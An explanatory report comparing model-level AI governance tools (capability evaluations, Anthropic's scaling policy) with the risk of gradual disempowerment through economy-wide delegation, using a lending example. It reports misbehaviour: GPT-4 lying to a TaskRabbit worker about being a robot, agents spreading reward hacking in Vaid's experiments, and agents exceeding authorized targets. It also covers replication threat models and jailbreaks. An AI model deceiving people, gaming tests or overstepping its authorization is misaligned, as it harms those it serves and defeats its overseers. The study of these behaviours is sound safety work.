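# Model-level AI governance tools and the risk of economy-wide delegation to AI

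## Single models and economy-wide delegation: the two things being compared

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and testing practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Between 2022 and 2024, much of it developed around the individual model, meaning one trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot. A company trains a model, testers check whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen, and the precautions the company must take depend on the result. Model-level governance, a term from Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, refers to rules and practices like these, which apply because of what a single model can do or how its developer trained it.

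Delegation means letting an AI system make decisions or do tasks without a person reviewing each one. For example, a bank delegates loan approvals when it lets software approve loans without anyone checking them. Each such step is small and usually sensible, but some researchers think the combined effect could be dangerous, because people might gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. This hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment, drew growing attention in 2025 and 2026.

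Comparing model-level tools with economy-wide delegation raises two questions. The first is what the tools could have detected, and whom they could have obliged to act, if the danger came from millions of ordinary decisions passing to AI across an economy. The second is whether having those tools influenced which dangers researchers and officials paid attention to. The questions need separate answers, because a tool may be poorly suited to a danger without distracting anyone from it.

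### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI to do harm, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories capture only the last link in a causal chain. Policy then focuses on that link too, through ethics guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

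They wanted a third perspective, which they called structural, that looks at how a technology changes everyone's environment and incentives. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to bring on the First World War because interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways would have had this effect without being misused or malfunctioning, though historians still argue over how much they mattered.

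A risk is structural if changing what one agent does would leave it about as high as before. By contrast, misuse becomes much less likely if a malicious user loses access, and an accident becomes much less likely if one engineer is more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

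Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. At the time, they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

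Still, that case had a date, a victim and an accountable company. Diffuse structural risk is the narrower class of danger that has none of these, because it arises from the combined effect of many uses of AI rather than from a single model, actor or event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in nearly the same terms, as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It places much of the work of managing that risk in how societies integrate AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

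Zwetsloot and Dafoe also worried that, without a structural perspective, AI policy could take on too narrow a range of problems with too limited a set of solutions. They wrote this more than four years before any AI company published a scaling policy, so it is a prediction, not evidence that model-level tools narrowed policy attention in this way.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

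Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early description of such a drift. Its first half starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice deserves his vote can't do this, because there is no quick way to measure success. Machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well.

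Institutions pursue proxies for what people want, such as profit for value to consumers or reported crime for actual crime. These proxies work well enough until someone optimises very hard for them. A police force that optimises for few complaints and a reported sense of security can end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people notice such problems and fix the measures. As the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, fixing the measures also requires automated trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

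The story describes a world in which engineers fail at intent alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), but Christiano said in the comments under the essay that his median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. When another researcher, Carl Shulman, questioned him there, Christiano also agreed that an outright machine takeover would follow the slow phase fairly soon, perhaps after about a year, so an onlooker might barely notice the slow phase.

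*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drops the first of these conditions. It argues that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully pursues its own local goals. On its account, economies and states have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions needed people. Household spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, so the American economy has depended on people as both customers and workers. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse an order.

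As AI takes over the work, that need weakens. Firms that insist on strict human oversight decide more slowly and fall behind firms that don't. Once a task looks likely to be automated, employers and workers stop investing in the skill, which makes it harder to go back. The effects also spread between domains. Companies that profit from replacing workers have more money to influence law and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. People might stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

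The paper's closest evidence to a natural experiment is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue. Such governments depend less on their citizens and become more autonomous from them. This supports the direction of the argument but gives little evidence of how fast the change would happen or where it would end. The rest of the evidence is mostly economic reasoning and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions where the tipping points lie and how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They suggest measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises.

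### The tools and their four parts

While this argument was taking shape, governments and AI companies were building something else. The main steps were these:

- **2022:** The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, starts the evaluation team that later becomes METR and tests OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release.
- **May 2023:** Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out a case for capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can perform the tasks that a path to extreme harm depends on.
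- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities.
- **October 2023:** A US executive order requires developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that training uses up.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes a policy of the same family, the Preparedness Framework.
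- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind follows with its Frontier Safety Framework, and companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish such documents.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

These tools differ a good deal in legal force, but they all have the same four parts: a unit, which is what the tool examines; a trigger, which sets it off; a duty-holder, who must respond; and a required act. In a typical company policy, the unit is one model, the trigger is a test result, the duty-holder is the developer, and the required act is to add safeguards or hold the model back.

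Regulation in general doesn't require those choices. In a fishing quota, for example, the unit is a whole fish stock and the trigger is the fleet's total catch. When the total nears the limit, every boat has to stop, including boats whose owners have done nothing unusual.

### The lending example

Suppose two hundred lenders decide on mortgages, car loans and credit for small firms. At the start, AI systems make 5% of these decisions without human review. Five years later, they make 90% without it. Throughout, the lenders use models already on sale. No developer trains a new model for the purpose, and none of the models gains a new capability.

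If each lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, the number that no person looks at rises from 100,000 to 1.8 million. None of these decisions is a catastrophe. A wrongly refused applicant has a bad week and tries another lender, and many of the decisions may well be better than a tired loan officer's. Each step also happens for ordinary reasons, because automated review costs less and borrowers prefer a lender who answers in a minute to one who takes ten days.

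Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual shows how little one lender's refusal to go along would change the outcome. If the lenders are of equal size and one keeps its unreviewed share at 5%, the share for the whole sector ends at 89.6% instead of 90%. That lender has probably lost customers, and the pressure on lenders to drop review is as strong as before.

The changes are harder to see in any one loan file. Lenders stop training credit officers, so after five years few people could take the work back. The systems are optimized for something measurable, such as repayment, and fewer staff can notice that sound firms in some district can no longer borrow. This alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because credit is one sector and the hypothesis requires similar shifts in hiring, purchasing, public administration and much else. The example assumes only that someone ought to be able to notice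 the shift and decide about it, not that the outcome is bad.

| Part of the tool | Typical company scaling policy | What the lending example would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One model | Lenders' use of AI, or the credit market as a whole |
| Trigger | A test shows a dangerous capability | A share that rises by about 17 percentage points a year |
| Duty-holder | The model's developer | Unsettled: lenders, a financial supervisor, perhaps developers |
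| Required act | Add safeguards or hold the model back | Unsettled: report the share, keep trained reviewers, cap delegation |

The example is stricter than the literature in holding AI capability fixed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption. That progress would give model-level tools new and stronger models to test. In the example, only the use of AI changes, and the question is whether anything detects that change.

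### Is gradual disempowerment a separate risk?

Not everyone accepts that there is a distinct danger here. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, agrees with parts of the paper but concludes that the convincing versions of its argument describe one of two familiar problems, either misaligned AI systems or power ending up with a small group of people.

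The critic points out that people without wages can still own capital, that capable AI can invest it for them, and that states can tax whatever AI systems earn. Wealth could end up with very few people, but humans would still own it. The critic also estimates that dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment is solved, those people will have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose influence despite solved alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Because a slow danger leaves time to respond, possibly with AI's help, the critic would postpone much of the work. The critic adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, given how people make decisions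 now.

Authors of the paper answered in the comments, and the first thing one of them queried was the word "aligned". Suppose it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts among those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Then, this author holds, the convincing versions need neither misalignment nor concentrated power. An institution's AI will serve the institution, and the person nominally at its head may count for little. The author's illustration is British tax collection. In the thirteenth century the king had a real say over customs revenue; His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects in the king's name, and he has next to none. (Another commenter retorted that English kings lost their powers through rebellion, a beheading and an overthrow, which resembles a takeover more than a drift.)

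Another reply was that owning capital protects people only while a state enforces their ownership. Someone who lives entirely on assets has no income left if they lose them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn. There was also an argument that if safer systems perform noticeably worse, competition will lead firms to deploy less safe ones, even when engineers know how to build safe ones.

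The critic conceded that a world of somewhat misaligned AI systems that don't seek power, but spread because competition rewards their use, is a distinct threat worth some thought. The critic still considered such a world probably unstable, because millions of AI researchers could be put to work on the remaining flaws. Much of the remaining dispute is about how broadly to define "misaligned". In the lending example, each system does what its lender wants, so none is misaligned by the developer's standard, though quite possibly all are if alignment means serving everyone the AI affects.

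The answer affects how much of the danger the tools of 2022 to 2024 could cover. If the replies are right, every model on the market could pass its tests while the drift went on. If the critic is right about misalignment, model-level tools cover more of the danger than they first seem to, because misalignment is a property of a model and testers can at least look for it before release. The tools are less useful for the critic's other branch, the concentration of power. By the critic's own account, power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it, when elites let markets, competition and cultural change run their course, and it is hard to see which test result for a single model would warn of that.

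## Capability evaluations: what a test of one model can and cannot show

A capability evaluation starts from a threat model, a specified path from an AI system to a harm. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, in which a model gets money and computing power, copies itself to new servers and keeps running without human help.

### From threat model to release decision

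To test whether a model can replicate without letting it do so, testers use proxy tasks, which are smaller jobs that a replicating model would have to manage. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, a 2023 report on the method, includes setting up a Bitcoin wallet as one such task.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model is capable of. A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals wrote a scaffolding program around it. The program sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions, carried out the action the model chose, reported the result and repeated the cycle. A human overseer watched and could step in. One session required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get it solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment.

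GPT-4 did badly at the replication task as a whole. *ARC Evals new report*, which covers agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get near the danger threshold unless they could fine-tune the models (train them further). But better scaffolding and prompting made a large difference, and fine-tuning by the developers for unrelated reasons could too. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed.

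Testers then compare the results with a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No single score corresponds to "meaningful help". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, someone had to make an overall judgment from Anthropic's measurements of how much the model helped novices, how well it automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions.

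The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's policy, the company does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical", the level above, also needs safeguards during development.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes this kind of testing throughout a model's life. Developers would test weaker predecessors to forecast what a new model might do, then test the new model at intervals during training and again before release, with outside researchers and auditors checking the work. Worrying results could lead them to pause training, change the method, settle for a smaller model or restrict access. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, but leaves out generally useful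 ones, such as understanding text. This is reasonable for a threat model that involves a terrorist, but the lenders in the lending example are buying the model mainly for its ability to understand text.

### Testing in 2026

The steps are much the same in 2026, but the models fail far less often. When Google tested its first Gemini models in 2023, they could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. Agents built on them weren't close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks, according to the technical report *Gemini* (2023).

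OpenAI's launch announcement for its recent model *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Because Astra's training data might have included old flaws, OpenAI also built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months.

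Some tests now measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and OpenAI reports that Astra did so in none. Outside testers have also widened their work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a move from measuring capabilities to assessing a model's overall risk, including reviews of companies' own risk reports.

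A test that a model passes completely can't register any further improvement. In January, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its updated set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement had also become more difficult.

Capability can also grow after the test without new training, through what Goemans and colleagues call non-model gains. A user can let the model compute for longer, build a better scaffold, or add something the developer never had, such as classified data. With one technique for using more computation on each answer, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues see developers estimating what a user with given resources could get out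 of a model in a given time, instead of trying to find the model's maximum capability.

### Why test before release at all?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for regulating at this point, based on three problems.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. (Researchers dispute how real these jumps are.) Users also find abilities that the developer missed. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step.
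- **Deployment safety.** Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Often the harm depends on context that the developer can't see, since the same writing skill serves an office memo and a propaganda campaign.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost very little. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model that February, and within about a week users had posted it on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then used it to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

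The best chance to act is before a model's release if its capabilities are unknown and nobody can recall it or reliably stop its misuse. Anderljung and colleagues also used this argument against relying on sector-specific rules. Such rules cover hospitals and power companies, but they don't reach criminals or hostile governments, which operate without licences.

Anderljung and colleagues' argument is convincing for the dangers they had in mind, but it is weak in the lending example. Nobody is surprised that the model can assess a loan application, lenders use it as its developer intended, and it spreads because they pay for it. Lenders are also easy to identify, so sector rules can cover them. Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies, so the example limits the scope of their argument without refuting it.

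### Capability and delegation are different quantities

A capability evaluation estimates how well a model can perform the tasks that matter for some threat model. The estimate is only as good as the proxy tasks and the elicitation.

Delegation needs a different measure. Suppose there are n organisations. Organisation i makes a share wᵢ of all the decisions in question, and it leaves a fraction dᵢ of its own decisions to AI without case-by-case review. Total delegation is then

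D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. With 200 lenders of equal size, each weight is 1/200, and if every lender moves from 5% to 90%, D rises from 0.05 to 0.9.

The weights matter because counting adopters can mislead. Suppose ten large lenders make half of all the loans. If only those ten move to 90%, D reaches 0.475, although 95% of lenders have changed nothing.

The formula for D doesn't include the model. C(m) influences each lender's choice, but so do the wages of loan officers, the speed of competitors and the attitude of the financial supervisor. In the lending example, these other influences cause the whole change. A tester who ran the same evaluation every year would get the same score each time, apart from noise, while lenders moved 85 of every 100 decisions from humans to AI.

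Shevlane and colleagues knew about this gap and put structural risks outside the scope of their paper because such risks depend so heavily on factors external to the model. Their co-authors included Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, and Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*. Yet the paper's examples of extreme harm include "widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations", so it covers this outcome while excluding one of the main routes to it.

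### When every lender makes the same mistake

A second gap would remain even if D stayed constant. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 2% of sound applicants, and one sound applicant applies to all five. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the applicant is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same model and make exactly the same errors, the chance is 2%.

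For a million sound applicants who each try five lenders, the expected results are:

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants refused at least once | about 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Applicants refused by all five | about 0.003 | 20,000 |

An accuracy test gives 98% whether the five lenders share one model or use independent ones. Sharing a model spares most of the people who would otherwise have been wrongly refused by one lender, but anyone the shared model wrongly refuses is refused by all five. A better model doesn't necessarily fix this. If the shared model's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, its score would rise to 99%, but it would still shut out 10,000 people who would almost certainly have got a loan from at least one of five less accurate but independent lenders.

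When one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere they are used. Goemans and colleagues call this danger monoculture, citing work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) and by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022). They class it as a diffusion effect, which comes from widespread use and which testers can't predict by studying a model on its own. Another diffusion effect is cascading failure, in which AI agents in a connected system, such as a financial market, set off one another's mistakes.

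The two columns are extremes, and the real change would be smaller than the gap between them. Human loan officers don't make fully independent errors, since they may read the same credit report and share the same prejudices. Lenders who buy the same model may also add their own data and rules. But even a small overlap matters. Suppose the five lenders make a single shared decision in 10% of cases and decide independently in the rest. The chance that all five wrongly refuse someone is then about 0.2%, or 2,000 of the million people.

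In principle, it isn't difficult to measure the overlap by running several lenders' systems on the same applications and counting how often they make mistakes on the same ones. But this requires access to the systems the lenders use, which a developer testing its own model before release doesn't have.

### Agents that behave differently in a group

So far each model has behaved in the market as it did in the test, but that may not hold when AI agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

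Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The agent was told not to use tricks to get past the tests. It could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

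Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

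Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters was 12% after the same three rounds.

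When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Some of the cheating in teams came from a sentence in the instructions rather than from imitation. The sentence said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of the 68 agents that worked alone with it cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the numbers don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

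Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The study therefore undermines model-level testing less than it first appears to. A clean result for an agent working alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. But models differ in how easily they follow a bad example, and a tester can measure this by putting the model in a simulated team, as Vaid recommends.

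It is uncertain how far this applies to lending. Rival lenders don't normally read one another's loan files, so this kind of cheating would spread more easily inside one lender, or among agents that share a supplier's records.

### Can tests of useful work give early warning?

Someone who favours capability testing could argue that firms won't give AI work it can't do. If so, testers should be able to predict delegation by measuring how well AI does ordinary, economically useful work. Several groups now measure this.

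OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that professionals wrote for 44 occupations, which take a person about seven hours each on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of the comparisons by February 2026. The newest rankings come from a separate version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, where Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are too close at the top to rank. This version has compared models only with one another, so it can't show what share of their work is now at a human level.

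The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans, that took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects (Mazeika 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

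METR's 50% time horizon measures how long a person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had so few very long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons also don't transfer to every kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the models did no worse on projects that took people longer.

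Results on work that calls for judgement are weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

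A government that followed these tests would have a fair idea of which kinds of work AI might take on next. A jump from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is a good reason to start watching freelance work closely.

A firm can delegate work to AI as soon as it believes the results are good enough, and that belief may be wrong. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A client who relied on such a judge would accept nearly three times as many projects as the human evaluators did.

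Adoption can also lag behind capability. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. In the lending example, the models could do the job from the first day, so a test of loan assessment would have had the same worrying result when D was 0.05 as when D was 0.9. Telling these situations apart requires data on what the lenders do, which studies of real-world use collect.

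The scores also don't measure oversight. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still plan, delegate and check the output even if models scored almost perfectly. But in the lending example, the only thing that changes from start to end is whether a loan officer reads the model's recommendation, and the model would get the same score either way.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether a firm could return work to people after delegating it to AI. All three that Brand and Burnham reviewed, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give the AI a single brief and grade a single delivery. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the index also leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation. A lender that has lost its credit officers might need years to train new ones, and no test of the model would reveal that.

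Even a timely warning helps only if someone is responsible for responding to it. The threat models that METR found most often in company policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model could become excellent at assessing loans without getting any closer to the capability thresholds for those threats. Its developer's if-then commitments (promises to add a safeguard once a model reaches a given capability) would then require no new safeguards.

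## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: commitments tied to a model's capabilities

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy built on if-then commitments. It has since revised the policy eight times and explained most of the changes, so outsiders can follow what happened as it tried to keep these commitments.

### The if-then idea

METR proposed in 2023 that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the proposal and later joined Anthropic, developed the idea in 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called a capability that triggers such a duty a "tripwire". For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must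 have safeguards that stop users from getting that guidance.

Tying commitments to a model's capabilities lets people agree on what to do about a danger even if they disagree about how soon it will arrive. A developer who thinks a dangerous capability is decades away loses little by making the commitment. But someone has to be able to tell when a model has reached that capability, and the safeguards may take years to build, so work on them has to start well before then.

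METR also considered what would happen if cautious companies slowed down and careless ones didn't. It suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if it had exhausted its other options, including pressing hard for regulation, and told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he wanted the policies to push companies to improve safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about which capabilities were dangerous. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never one of his main goals.

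An if-then commitment can depend on something other than a model's capability. For example, it could require lenders to keep trained reviewers if more than half of credit decisions go through without human review. But METR and Anthropic were writing for developers, who control their models and know much less about how customers divide work between staff and software.

### Safety levels, 2023 to 2025

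The first version of Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, which paired more dangerous capabilities with stricter protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. One of the capabilities that originally triggered stricter protections was autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4.

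In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic demoted replication to a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing rather than stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, but later concluded that replication, at the level it originally had in mind, didn't justify the next set of protections. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

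By then Anthropic had been trying to follow its policy for a year, and its policy page lists where it fell short (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one area, the testers hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, and would instead have to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

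Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the company's security had to withstand. Both revisions kept the central promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

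Also in May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of protections, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone. He and METR had imagined a single line between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its two thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that ruling this out now took more subjective judgment than it liked.

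### What the promises changed inside Anthropic

In February 2026, Karnofsky published his view of how the policy had affected the company. He had been pushing to replace it for about a year and led the work on its successor, so he had reason to dwell on its faults, but he also credits it with real achievements.

The clearest example is protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on biological weapons. Researchers worked on classifiers, which screen users' prompts and the model's answers, largely because the policy called for them. Engineers then had to run these filters cheaply in live products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partner companies that offered Claude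 had to run the filters too. These teams had different managers and priorities, but they worked together because the goal was public and a senior officer was responsible for it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Even this safeguard had a large gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says the company left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of work with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. The policy evidently made the filters a priority without ensuring that staff applied them everywhere.

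Its effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work faster and put more effort into preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In particular, it limited how much data could leave its systems in a given time. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that it left too little effort for the many small, duller improvements that help against all sorts of attack.

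The problem was worse at the next levels, which people understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Finding that a model had reached those capabilities would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

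This is one insider's account, and he couldn't compare the company with a similar one that had no such policy. It is still good evidence that the choice of thresholds affected what staff worked on. But the shifts he describes were all between defences against misuse, theft and misaligned models, and he doesn't mention anyone giving up work on slower, economy-wide dangers.

### The 2026 rewrite

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

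The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", but it does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

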